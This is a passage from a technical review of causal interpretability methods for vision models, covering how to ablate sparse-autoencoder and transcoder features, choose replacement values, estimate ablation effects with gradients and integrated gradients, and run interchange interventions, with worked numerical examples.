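Subtracting feature 1 leaves (0.6, 0.8) and a logit of 1.4, a drop of 2.0. Rebuilding gives the same result because there is no reconstruction error yet. Projection removes the full 2.6 along d_1, which leaves (0, 0.8) and a logit of 0.8, a drop of 2.6. The extra 0.6 comes from feature 2, which points partly along d_1.

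The difference is clearer still for an image that contains only feature 2, with activations (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting feature 1 changes nothing, because its coefficient is zero. Projection still lowers the logit by 0.6, so an experimenter could report that the network relies on feature 1 for this image, even though the feature is absent.

Subtraction and projection agree when the directions are at right angles and the dictionary is exact. But a dictionary with more directions than units cannot have all its directions at right angles. In an exact NMF dictionary, projection always removes at least as much along d_i as subtraction does, because the dot product of two non-negative directions is never negative. SAE directions can have negative dot products, so projection may remove more or less than subtraction does.

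Zeroing a single unit projects the activations onto the other units' axes. The random-direction test of Zhou and colleagues, which zeroed one coordinate of the rotated activations, was also a projection. Projection is the right choice for testing whether the network uses anything along a direction. Subtraction is usually better for testing reliance on one dictionary feature, but it depends on an accurate coefficient. If a feature's true coefficient is 2 and the encoder gives 1.5, subtraction leaves a quarter of the feature behind.

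### Reconstruction error

Suppose the actual activations are (2.7, 1.0) and the SAE's encoder still gives coefficients of 2 and 1. The reconstruction is (2.6, 0.8), so the error is (0.1, 0.2). The intact logit is 3.7.

| Removing feature 1 | Activations passed on | Logit | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | (2.7, 1.0) | 3.7 | – |
| Subtraction | (0.7, 1.0) | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Projection | (0, 1.0) | 1.0 | 2.7 |
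| Rebuilding without the error | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Rebuilding with the error added back | (0.7, 1.0) | 1.7 | 2.0 |

When the experimenter removes feature 1 and rebuilds the activation without the error term, the logit drops by 2.3. Removing the feature causes 2.0 of that drop. The other 0.3 comes from leaving out the dictionary's error, and would occur even if the experimenter removed no feature.

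Stevens and colleagues fix this by adding the error back. They encode and rebuild the activations, record the error, change the chosen coefficient, rebuild again and add the recorded error before running the rest of the network. For a coefficient set to zero, this gives

x′ = (x̂ − z_i d_i) + (x − x̂) = x − z_i d_i,

which is subtraction. Li defines ablation directly as subtraction, and includes a detail that is easy to miss in practice. His SAEs work on activations that he has centred and divided by a scale α, so a feature's contribution in the network's own units is α z_i d_i. Leaving out α would remove the wrong amount.

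Another fix is to compare the ablated reconstruction with the intact reconstruction. In the example, the logit falls from 3.4 to 1.4, again a drop of 2.0. In a real network the two fixes can give different results, because the later layers are nonlinear and may respond differently to reconstructed activations than to the original ones.

A reconstruction that barely lowers accuracy can still change many of a network's answers. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) replaced all 12 MLPs of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, with transcoders. An MLP is the part of a transformer block that processes each token separately, and a transcoder is a sparse approximation that learns to predict the MLP's output from its input. On images of icons, accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 72.9%, but the replacement changed the top answer for 9.8% of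 images before any feature was removed.

CRAFT passes on rebuilt activations without the error. To score each feature, Fel and colleagues multiply every coefficient by a random number M_j between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations and record the output Y. They repeat this many times and compute the total Sobol index,

S_i = E[Var(Y | all M_j except M_i)] / Var(Y),

which is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when only feature i's multiplier can vary. Like the Shapley value, the index gives credit to a feature that matters only when another is weak.

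Sobol indices and logit drops are on different scales. In the two-direction example without error, subtracting feature 1 lowers the logit by 2.0 (59% of the total), and subtracting feature 2 lowers it by 1.4 (41%). Their Sobol indices are 0.67 and 0.33, because variance depends on the square of each effect. The index also ignores sign, so a feature that suppresses a class can score as high as one that supports it.

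Fel and colleagues tested the Sobol ranking on more than 100,000 images by removing features in order of importance. The class score fell faster than when they ordered the features by TCAV, an older method that uses the slope of the output along a concept's direction. Both orderings used the same reconstruction, so reconstruction error probably does not explain the difference. But the test somewhat favours the Sobol index, because both are computed by shrinking the features' coefficients and rebuilding the activations.

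One advantage of leaving out the error with NMF is that what remains is a sum of non-negative contributions, so a layer after a ReLU never receives a negative value. Subtracting a feature's contribution from the original activation can produce negative values. For example, if a unit's activation is 1.0 and the dictionary reconstructs it as 1.2, with 1.1 from one feature and 0.1 from another, subtracting the larger contribution leaves −0.1.

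Adding the error back also keeps any part of the pattern that the dictionary missed. A pattern may also need several directions to represent it. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun trained dictionaries whose features are groups of up to 16 directions that become active together. The 32,000 features they found in the vision transformer DINOv3 used about two to four dimensions each, on average. If they are right, subtracting one SAE direction will often remove only part of a concept, and a small logit drop would be weak evidence that the network does not use the rest.

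### Where to remove the feature

A feature has a separate coefficient at each position in a convolutional layer and for each token in a transformer. Removing the feature everywhere tests whether the network relies on it anywhere in the image, while removing it from one patch tests only whether the network relies on that occurrence. If a photograph shows two wheels of a car, removing a wheel feature from one of them may not change the output because the feature is still present at the other.

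In a vision transformer, the measured effect also depends on which tokens are used to compute the output. Changing the patch tokens at the last layer cannot affect a classifier that uses only the class token, as in Huang and Chang's counting experiment. Editing the class token directly avoids this problem, but an SAE trained only on patch tokens may reconstruct the class token poorly. Li subtracts each feature from every token of the layer and compares every token that the encoder returns, which detects changes that would not affect a particular classifier.

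The choice of layer determines how much of the computation the removal can affect. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that a graffiti feature in one layer of an ImageNet transformer contributed to a "freight car" feature in the next. Removing the graffiti feature in the earlier layer can weaken the freight-car feature, but removing it one layer later leaves the freight-car feature intact because the network has already computed it.

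After an experimenter removes a feature from an early layer, later layers may compute it again from other information. The experimenter can remove it from several layers, but each layer normally has its own dictionary, so they have to decide which features correspond. The coefficients must also come from the altered run. For example, removing a feature in layer 6 may reduce its contribution in layer 7, in which case subtracting the original layer-7 contribution would remove too much.

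A cross-layer transcoder is a dictionary that includes connections between layers. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) uses sparse features computed in earlier layers to jointly reconstruct the MLP outputs of later ones. Because a feature can contribute to several layers, removing it completely means subtracting its contribution from each.

### Suppressing features in image models

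Stevens and colleagues tested single SAE features on bird classification and on semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every part of an image. For bird classification, they trained an SAE on layer 11 of CLIP using ImageNet images. They then trained a linear classifier on CLIP's final class token to distinguish 200 species, and it reached 79.9% accuracy.

In the main example, they selected the wing of a blue jay and found a feature whose most strongly activating images showed blue feathers. When they suppressed this feature, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. Suppressing a yellow-feather feature changed the prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, and suppressing a feature for black necklace markings changed it from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler.

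We would expect these changes if the features meant what their images suggest. But they are selected examples, and Stevens and colleagues report no success rate over many birds and features. A similar species may also have already had the second-highest score, in which case almost any edit that lowered the blue jay's score could produce the same switch. A stronger test would also suppress random features that change the activations by the same amount, and compare how often each kind of edit leads to the expected species.

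The segmentation test used DINOv2, with an SAE on layer 11 and a linear classifier that labelled each patch. The classifier scored 35.1 out of 100 on mean overlap between predicted and true regions, well below the best systems but good enough for the demonstration. Stevens and colleagues suppressed a sand feature on every patch and then ran the final transformer layer. The classifier relabelled the sandy patches as "earth, ground" or "water", while its labels for the other patches hardly changed. In another image, suppressing a car feature removed the cars and a van from the predicted segmentation.

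Stevens and colleagues take the stability of the other patches as evidence that the SAE's features are functionally independent. I think this is too strong. If the sand feature has a coefficient of zero on a patch of sky, subtracting it doesn't change that patch's activations, however much the sand and sky directions overlap. The patch can change only through attention in the one remaining layer. The result is good evidence that the sand feature is active mostly on sand, but testing independence would require patches where several features are active together.

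Stevens and colleagues' interface also lets users set a feature's value below zero. This goes beyond ablation because it adds a contribution in the opposite direction, so a changed prediction would not show that the network had relied on the feature's original value.

### A video test that measures the probe

In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) provide accuracy figures and a random control. They ran DINOv2 on short videos of people handling objects and trained TopK SAEs on its final layer, with 6,144 features and 64 active per token. A temporal version of the SAE was also trained to produce similar coefficients at the same position in consecutive frames. They trained a linear probe on each SAE's coefficients to recognise 174 kinds of action. They then set the features with the largest probe weights to zero and measured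 accuracy again without retraining the probe.

| Features set to zero | Standard SAE, highest weights | Standard SAE, random | Temporal SAE, highest weights | Temporal SAE, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1% | 19.1% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 18.1% | 19.2% | 10.9% | 20.4% |
| 50 | 16.3% | 19.2% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| 100 | 17.4% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| 500 | 17.3% | 18.7% | 14.1% | 17.4% |

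When Dokme and Vishwanath zeroed ten features of the temporal SAE, the probe's accuracy fell by almost half, while zeroing ten random features had no clear effect. In the standard SAE, zeroing the top 50 features lowered it by only 2.8 points. This test measures how much the probe relies on its inputs, not what DINOv2 relies on, because they zeroed the coefficients after DINOv2 had finished its computation. The large drop is also less surprising because they chose the features by the size of the probe's weights.

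In another experiment, they trained an SAE whose decoder directions stayed random, so that it learned only its encoder. A probe on its coefficients scored 19.6%, compared with 19.7% for an SAE with learned directions. The probe does not use the decoder, so its accuracy does not show whether the dictionary's directions matter to the network. Subtracting a feature does use them, because it removes z_i d_i from the activations.

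The table also shows why testing one ablation size is not enough. In the temporal SAE, accuracy recovered from 10.9% with ten features removed to 16.1% with 100 removed. Dokme and Vishwanath attribute such recoveries to features with positive and negative weights in the probe. Removing a feature that counts against the correct action can undo some of the damage from removing one that counts for it. For each kind of SAE, they reported the checkpoint most sensitive to ablation, which probably makes the drops larger than usual.

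Testing DINOv2 itself would require subtracting the features' contributions at an earlier layer, running the remaining layers and giving the final activations to an action classifier. The result would still depend on the classifier, because DINOv2 has no action classes of its own, but it would also depend on the DINOv2 layers that run after the subtraction.

### Circuits made of dictionary features

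A circuit is a set of features in different layers and the connections through which they affect an output. Kim and colleagues built such circuits for three vision transformers: a supervised ImageNet classifier, DINOv2 and CLIP. They trained a TopK SAE on the vectors that pass from each layer to the next and averaged each feature's activity over all tokens. They kept the reconstruction error as a separate node in every layer. They started from the features that most affected a class's logit and worked backwards, selecting the features in each earlier layer that had the strongest estimated effects on those already chosen.

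Kim and colleagues tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images by measuring how much of the class score remained when they kept only the circuit and how much was lost when they removed it. They repeated both tests at several circuit sizes and summarised the results as areas under the curves. The table shows the results for the ImageNet classifier, with features and units selected by the same method.

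| Circuit | Score kept by the circuit alone | Score lost without the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Selected SAE features | 94.1% | 99.6% |
| Random SAE features | 30.2% | 78.1% |
| Selected units | 61.4% | 94.2% |
| Random units | 24.9% | 81.0% |

Keeping the circuit (the sufficiency test) distinguishes features from units much better than removing it does. Removing random nodes already destroys about 80% of the score, so removing carefully selected nodes can lower it only a little further. In the sufficiency test, features also far outperformed units in DINOv2 (85.1% to 42.8%) and CLIP (82.3% to 32.4%).

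These differences may partly reflect the error nodes. A single error node can carry everything the dictionary missed in a layer, while a unit carries one coordinate. A circuit with the same number of nodes can therefore hold much more information if one of them is an error node. Scores for the feature circuits without error nodes would help test this explanation.

Kim and colleagues also removed individual features to reduce the classifier's reliance on misleading cues. For example, freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti, so the network may treat graffiti as evidence for a freight car. For each of seven classes with a known misleading cue, they inspected the circuit for one image, identified the misleading feature and ablated it. They then measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image of the class gets a higher class score than a randomly chosen image with only the cue.

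The average AUC across the classes rose from 0.854 to 0.904, which means the share of pairs in the wrong order fell by about a third, from 14.6% to 9.6%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 0.849 to 0.848. The SpuFix method, which analyses all the training images of a class to find misleading cues, reached an AUC of 0.917.

This is stronger evidence of reliance than the bird examples, because Kim and colleagues chose each feature from one image and measured the effect on many others. Removing the feature also reduced the specific error that its meaning predicts, which general damage to the network would be unlikely to do. The results do not show how often the method would work for classes without a known misleading cue, because they come from classes where earlier research had already found one.

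## Replacement values and gradient estimates

Subtracting a dictionary feature sets its coefficient to zero, just as most single-unit studies set the unit to zero. But zero is only one possible replacement value. To replace the coefficient with any value v, the experimenter computes

x′ = x − (z_i − v) d_i,

and for a single unit simply overwrites the activation with v. Different values of v answer different questions about the feature, and can give very different scores. The gradient estimates that researchers use to screen many units also assume a replacement value.

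### Zero, the mean, or a value from another image

Replacing a feature with zero tests what the network does when the feature is absent. This makes sense for a unit that follows a ReLU or for an SAE coefficient, because both are often exactly zero on natural images, but it makes less sense for an entry of a transformer token. If that entry stays between 8 and 10 on every image, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input unlike any they normally receive, and the damage may come from that unusual input rather than from the loss of the feature. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, likewise argues that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

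Replacing a feature with its mean tests how much the output depends on the feature's variation between images. A unit that equals 9 on every image gets a score of zero, however heavily the later layers weight it. Changes on different images can also cancel when averaged. In the earlier two-unit example, replacing feature B with its mean lowers the logit by 3 on the half of images with B and raises it by 3 on the other half, so the average logit drop is zero. An experimenter who uses the mean should report the drop only on images that contain the feature, or use a measure that counts changes in both directions.

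The mean can also be a value that no image produces. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 on 90 images and 10 on another 10, so its mean is 1. Zeroing the unit changes 10 activations by 10, a total change of 100. Setting it to the mean changes 90 activations by 1 and 10 activations by 9, a total of 180. The mean gives the smallest total squared change of any constant (900, against 1,000 for zero), but it changes the activation on every image, including the 90 where the unit was inactive.

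Morcos and colleagues found that replacing channels with their means was more damaging than setting them to zero. They removed more and more channels from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and computed the means separately for each position in the channel. They published the result as a plot in an appendix, without giving numbers for the size of the gap, and did not test why it occurred. If most channels are inactive on most images, the reason may be that setting many of them to their means fills the layer with weak signals that rarely occur together.

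Resample ablation replaces a unit's value with its value on another image, so the replacement is one the unit really takes. But it also brings in some of the other image's content. If an experimenter copies a wheel channel's activations from a street photograph into the run on a kitchen photograph, the network may respond as if the kitchen contained a car. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information about the original input. Spoofing also includes activations that contradict each other, in combinations that never occurred in training.

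A single donor image may be unusual, so the experimenter should average over many. If the logit is linear in the feature, the average logit over all donors equals the logit under mean replacement, so any difference between the two methods comes from nonlinearity or from the output measure. To compare two conditions, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), another language-model study, drew one random replacement per component and used it in both, so that the difference between conditions could not come from different draws.

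### The least damaging constant

Li and Janson wanted to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces a component with the constant

a* = argmin_a E[L(output with the component set to a, intact output)],

where L is a loss that measures how far the altered output is from the intact one, and E is an average over the chosen inputs. They start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent.

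No replacement that ignores the current input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. A random replacement, such as a value from an independently chosen image, is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is an average of the losses those constants would give. That average cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses.

The tests used language models. On a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name, optimal ablation caused 33.0% as much loss as mean replacement, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zeroing for the median attention head or MLP in GPT-2-small. Li and Janson attribute all the additional loss from the other three methods to spoofing. The ratios also suggest that mean replacement usually did less damage than zeroing, the reverse of what Morcos and colleagues found, so neither can be the safer default for every network.

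The optimal constant can still be a value that never occurs in the data. Suppose an output is max(0, z − 3), and z is 0 on half the images and 4 on the rest, so the intact outputs are 0 and 1. Replacing z with either zero or its mean of 2 gives an output of 0 on every image and an average squared error of 0.5. The best constant is 3.5, which is not the value of z on any image. It gives an output of 0.5 on every image and an error of 0.25.

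A more serious problem arises in tests on one class. If a snow unit has about the same value in every photograph of a ski resort, both the best constant for those photographs and their mean will be close to that value. Setting the unit to either changes almost nothing, so the unit appears unimportant even if the network could not recognise ski resorts without it. The unit may do a lot to distinguish ski resorts from kitchens even though it does not distinguish one ski resort from another. To test that, the experimenter should compute the constant from images of many classes.

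Later work on language models confirmed that the replacement value affects the result. When *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) replaced everything outside a circuit, the original prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with values from other inputs. Zeroing also removes components that suppress the prediction, so the target logit can rise above its value in the intact model. Bau and colleagues' sufficiency test on ski resorts, which set 492 units to zero, could have the same bias.

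*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats each replacement as a dose, measured relative to how much the component differs between two paired prompts. When the replacement is a zero, mean or resampled value, the dose depends on the data and varies from pair to pair. The same replacement rule can therefore intervene much more strongly on one feature than on another.

### Estimating an ablation from a gradient

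Let f(x) be the measured output as a function of a layer's activations. For a small change δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ,

where the gradient ∇f(x) lists the slope of the output with respect to each unit. Zeroing unit i changes that coordinate by −x_i and leaves the others alone, so

f(x) − f(x with x_i = 0) ≈ x_i ∂f/∂x_i.

The right-hand side is Gradient×Input, the unit's value times the partial derivative. In a convolutional layer, the experimenter sums this product over all positions in the channel.

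Subtracting a dictionary feature means δ = −z_i d_i, which gives

f(x) − f(x − z_i d_i) ≈ z_i (∇f(x) · d_i).

For a replacement value of zero, the estimate is the coefficient z_i times the gradient's component along the feature's direction, if the direction has length one. For any other replacement value v, we replace z_i with z_i − v. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) points out that Gradient×Input implicitly uses a reference of zero. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes Gradient×Input as a first-order approximation of setting the input to zero.

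In the earlier dictionary example, the features had directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and coefficients 2 and 1. The logit was the sum of the two units, so its gradient is (1, 1). Multiplying each coefficient by the dot product of the gradient and the feature's direction gives estimates of 2 × 1 = 2.0 for feature 1 and 1 × 1.4 = 1.4 for feature 2. These are exactly the drops in the logit found by subtracting each feature.

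The estimates are exact because the logit is linear in each feature, so the slope at a feature's current value stays the same all the way down to zero. The logit only has to be linear in the feature being tested, with everything else held fixed. For an output of z_1 × z_2, both estimates are exact, but they add up to twice the output, as the separate drops did when the cat logit required both fur and whiskers.

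The method is attractive because it takes little compute. One forward and one backward pass produce an estimate for every unit and dictionary feature in a layer. Ablating each of Inception-v3's 17,216 filters separately would take 17,216 runs per image.

### Two numerical failures

Gradient×Input uses only the slope at the feature's current value, so its estimate is wrong when the slope changes between that value and the replacement value. The table shows two outputs that depend on one feature with a value of 4.

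| Output | Value at z = 4 | Slope at z = 4 | Gradient×Input | Value at z = 0 | True drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, z − 3) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| min(z, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the output is max(0, z − 3), the feature z has no effect until it passes 3. At z = 4, setting the feature to zero lowers the output by 1, but Gradient×Input predicts a drop of 4 because it extends the slope of 1 all the way to zero. The estimate also jumps at the threshold, from 0 at z = 2.9 to 3.1 at z = 3.1, while the output rises only from 0 to 0.1. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a ReLU whose threshold is 10.

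For min(z, 1), the output stops rising once the feature z reaches 1. At z = 4 the slope is zero, so the gradient estimate is zero, although removing the feature would eliminate the whole output. For screening, this error is more dangerous than an overestimate, because the experimenter will usually catch an overestimate when ablating the top-scoring features but will never ablate a feature that scores zero.

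Saturation of this kind is common when the measured output is a probability. Suppose a network chooses between two classes, their logits differ by 10, and one feature contributes all of that difference. The favoured class has a probability of 0.99995, where the softmax is almost flat, so Gradient×Input predicts a drop of about 0.0005, but removing the feature lowers the probability to 0.5. If the measured output were the logit difference, Gradient×Input would correctly predict a drop of 10.

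Real ablation can also miss a feature's contribution when the output is saturated, as it did when either fur or whiskers was enough for the cat logit. In a similar example from Shrikumar and colleagues, the output depends on the sum of two inputs but stops changing once the sum reaches 1. If both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero and ablating either input alone doesn't change the output.

### Integrated gradients

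Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the slope along a path instead of measuring it only at the end. They developed the method, integrated gradients, for inputs such as pixels, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) extends it to internal neurons. For dictionary coefficients z and a baseline z⁰, the score of feature i is

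IG_i = (z_i − z_i⁰) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂z_i (z⁰ + α(z − z⁰)) dα.

The baseline plays the role of the replacement value, and α moves all the coefficients together from the baseline to their actual values.

Integrated gradients corrects both failures in the table. As z goes from 0 to 4, the slope of max(0, z − 3) is 0 for the first three quarters of the path and 1 for the last quarter. The average slope is therefore ¼, and the score is 4 × ¼ = 1, the true drop. The slope of min(z, 1) is 1 for the first quarter and 0 afterwards, so its score is also 1. In general, the scores add up to f(z) − f(z⁰), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In Shrikumar and colleagues' example with two saturated inputs, integrated gradients gives each input 0.5, detecting an effect that both the gradient and single ablation miss.

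With several features, integrated gradients does not estimate the drop from removing one of them. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(z_1, z_2) with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Along the straight path, z_1 is always the smaller value, so it gets all the credit and z_2 gets none. A Shapley value would give each feature ½. But setting z_2 to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so an experimenter who wants the effect of removing z_2 alone still has to remove it.

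The scores also depend on the path. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths between the same two points also satisfy completeness, so a correct total does not show that the individual scores are correct.

Moving only one feature along the path would give its exact ablation effect, but so would a single run with the feature removed. The method saves time only when all the features move together. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking whether the scores add up to the difference in output and increasing the number of steps if they do not. With 50 steps, scoring a layer of 512 units takes 50 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 512 forward passes for single ablations.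 Ablation takes less computation when the layer has only a few active features.

### When gradient estimates are optimal

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, asked which scores best rank dictionary features. They rebuilt the activations from the coefficients, passed them to the later layers and treated each coefficient as an input to be scored. They then adapted three tests from research on pixel importance:

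- C-Deletion sets coefficients to zero in order of importance and records the class score after each removal. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better.
- C-Insertion begins with every coefficient at zero and restores them one at a time. A good ranking makes the score rise quickly, so a larger area is better.
- C-μFidelity removes random sets of features and measures the correlation between the sum of their importance scores and the fall in the output.

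Fel and colleagues proved that Gradient×Input, integrated gradients, Occlusion and RISE all achieve the best possible result on all three tests when the dictionary describes the penultimate layer. Occlusion is single ablation with zero as the replacement value. RISE multiplies the coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1 and averages the class score over runs in which the feature stays at full strength.

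The proof assumes that the class logit is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, with weights w. Each feature then adds z_i (w · d_i) to the logit regardless of the others. Gradient×Input and Occlusion both equal this amount, and RISE rescales it and adds a constant, which leaves the ranking unchanged. In the dictionary example, the contributions are 2.0 and 1.4. Removing the larger one first takes the logit from 3.4 to 1.4 and then to 0, while removing the smaller one first leaves it at 2.0 after the first step, so ranking by contribution gives the smaller area. The published derivation for integrated gradients includes an extra factor of ½, which appears to be a mistake because it would violate completeness, but it does not affect the ranking.

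The list excludes the plain gradient, w · d_i, because it is the same whether the feature is strong or absent. It also excludes the Sobol index that CRAFT uses, because that index ignores the sign of a feature's effect.

The theorem applies to fewer layers than it might seem. In ResNet-50, a linear classifier takes the averaged channels of the last block as input, so a dictionary of those averages satisfies the theorem's assumption. The last convolutional layer of a standard VGG-16 does not satisfy it, because further nonlinear layers follow. The output of the last block in a standard vision transformer does not satisfy it exactly either, because the model normalises its tokens before the classifier. If the measured output is a probability instead of a logit, no layer satisfies the assumption.

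For earlier layers, the evidence is experimental. Fel and colleagues tested eight importance measures at four depths of a ResNet-50, averaging over ten ImageNet classes, and all three tests gave better results towards the end of the network. We would expect this if the remaining computation becomes closer to linear, although the dictionaries also differ between layers. Colin and colleagues switched from ablation to Gradient×Input in a later version of their study. They cite this work as showing that Gradient×Input is faithful in latent spaces, which is a broader claim than the theorem supports.

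### When a gradient screen needs real ablation

An experimenter can rely on Gradient×Input alone if the measured output is linear in the feature between its actual value and the replacement value. This usually requires the output to be a logit and the feature to come from a layer that feeds directly into a linear classifier. For other layers, Li and Janson's objection applies: gradients are local, even when averaged over many inputs, and can misjudge a component's importance in a highly nonlinear network.

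For those layers, the experimenter should ablate every feature they intend to call important, using the same images, output measure and replacement value as in the screen. They should also ablate a random sample of the features that scored near zero, because saturation can give a low score to a feature the network relies on strongly. If none of 60 randomly chosen low scorers causes a large drop, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the low scorers would. If several cause large drops, the gradient ranking is not a safe filter for that layer, and the experimenter should ablate all the candidates. A claim that the network does not rely on one particular feature always requires ablating that feature, because a sample without large drops is weak evidence about any single low scorer.

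## Setting or swapping a feature, and editing the image

An ablation can show that an output gets worse without a feature. A more specific hypothesis also predicts what the network will do when the feature appears somewhere new. If a network recognises zebras by their stripes and their horse-like shape, adding the stripe feature while the network processes a photograph of a horse should make it answer "zebra". An experimenter can test this by setting the feature to a chosen value or by copying the value it takes on another image. The experimenter can also leave the network unchanged and edit the image, for example by removing the stripes from a photograph of a zebra.

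### Setting a feature

Setting a feature means giving it a value v, as in a replacement ablation, but on an image where the feature is absent. For a dictionary feature, this adds v d_i to the activations. Before running the test, the experimenter names the class that the network should output, and afterward checks whether it does.

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a small network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes only when both are 1. The network has two units and answers yes when their values add up to more than 1.8.

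| Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | no |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | no |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | no |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | yes |

On the inputs (0, 1), Geiger and colleagues set unit 1 to 1.34, which is higher than any value it takes on the four possible inputs. The score rose to 0.48 and the answer became yes. Switching on the first input would also give yes, but whether the experiment suggests that unit 1 represents that input depends on the value the experimenter picks. Setting the unit to 0.94 would still give yes, while setting it to 0.60, its value when both inputs are 1, would give no.

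High values are a problem because a large enough change to the activations in almost any direction, including a random one, will change a classifier's answer. If the classifier is linear, with weights w_c for class c, adding v d to the activations changes that class's logit by v (w_c · d). As v grows, the class with the largest w_c · d eventually has the highest logit, whatever the image shows. The experimenter should therefore take v from images that contain the pattern, and check that adding random vectors of the same size as v d does not produce the same class.

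A setting test can also miss a feature that the network uses. On the inputs (0, 0), setting unit 1 to 0.94 leaves the answer at no, because the network needs both inputs. Similarly, adding stripes to a photograph of a car should not make a network classify it as a zebra.

### Swapping a feature between two images

A swap replaces a feature's value with its value from a second image, so the experimenter does not have to choose the new value. Researchers call this an interchange intervention or activation patching. The experimenter chooses the two images so that the hypothesis predicts a particular answer from the network after the swap. Resample ablation also copies values between images, but it uses an arbitrary second image and measures how much the output changes.

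For a single unit, the steps are:

1. Choose a base image and a source image, and write down the answer that the hypothesis predicts after the swap.
2. Run the network on the source image and record the unit's activation.
3. Run the network on the base image as far as the same layer, and overwrite the unit with the recorded value.
4. Run the remaining layers and compare the answer with the prediction.

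In a convolutional network, step 2 records the channel's value at every position. If the source shows a wheel on the left and the base shows a car on the right, the copied wheel activations will be in the wrong place. Using pairs of images that differ in only one respect avoids this problem.

For a direction d of length one, the experimenter measures how far each activation vector extends along d and replaces the base's amount with the source's:

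x′ = x_base + (d · x_source − d · x_base) d.

Everything at right angles to d stays as it was in the base image. To swap several directions at once, the experimenter rotates the activations so that each direction becomes a coordinate, copies those coordinates from the source image and rotates back. For a dictionary feature, the feature's coefficients z can replace the dot products, which gives x′ = x_base + (z_source − z_base) d_i. Using coefficients instead of dot products makes the same difference here as subtracting a feature instead of projecting it out.

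The choice of direction matters in Geiger and colleagues' network. If unit 1 represents the first input, copying its value from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) should change the answer to yes. The copied value, 0.60, gives a score of −0.26, so the answer stays no. Swapping the component along the direction (0.94, 0.34) works better. That component is 0 for (0, 1) and 1 for (1, 1), so the swap produces the activations (0.60, 1.28) and the answer yes.

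Experimenters usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. This accuracy is hard to interpret without the score of a swap that does nothing. There are 16 ways to pair the network's four inputs as base and source, and the hypothesis predicts a changed answer for only four of these pairs, so a swap with no effect would score 12. Swapping the direction gives the predicted answer for all 16 pairs. Swapping unit 1 does so for 15, including three of the four where the answer should change.

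### Swaps inside vision-language models

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) used swaps to find where three models hold the information they need to read a scatter plot. Each model has a vision encoder, a vision transformer that turns the image into tokens. A language model then uses the tokens to answer a question, such as how many data points there are or what the coordinates of one of them are.

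Tartaglini and colleagues ran each model on pairs of plots that differed minimally. They copied the encoder's tokens from the run on one plot, the source, into the run on the other, at every position where either plot had a data point. These positions included both the point's new location and its old one, where the copied tokens came from blank background. They then counted how often the model gave the answer expected for the source plot.

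At the earliest encoder layer, the swap succeeded every time for all three models and all five tasks. This result is almost guaranteed, because each token depends only on its own patch before the first attention block. As Tartaglini and colleagues note, a swap at that point is equivalent to replacing the image. In the deeper layers, which are more informative, the data-point tokens mattered less relative to the whole layer, while the other tokens mattered about as much as before or more. Swapping the whole layer also succeeded more often than swapping either group of tokens alone.

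By the later layers of a vision transformer, attention has copied information about an object to tokens elsewhere in the image, so ablating a feature only in the object's own patches may leave much of that information in place. The study does not show which features carry the information, because it swapped whole token vectors. It also found that linear probes could read the correct coordinates from the vision encoder even when the model answered incorrectly, which is another case of a model failing to use information it encodes.

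### Learning which direction to swap

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which direction to swap, so Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns it. The experimenter writes the hypothesis as a small algorithm with named intermediate values, such as "the first pair of objects is the same". DAS then looks for a rotation of the layer's activations in which some of the new coordinates behave like those values. At each training step, it swaps these coordinates between inputs and compares the network's output with the algorithm's after the equivalent swap. It then adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the difference, leaving the network's weights unchanged.

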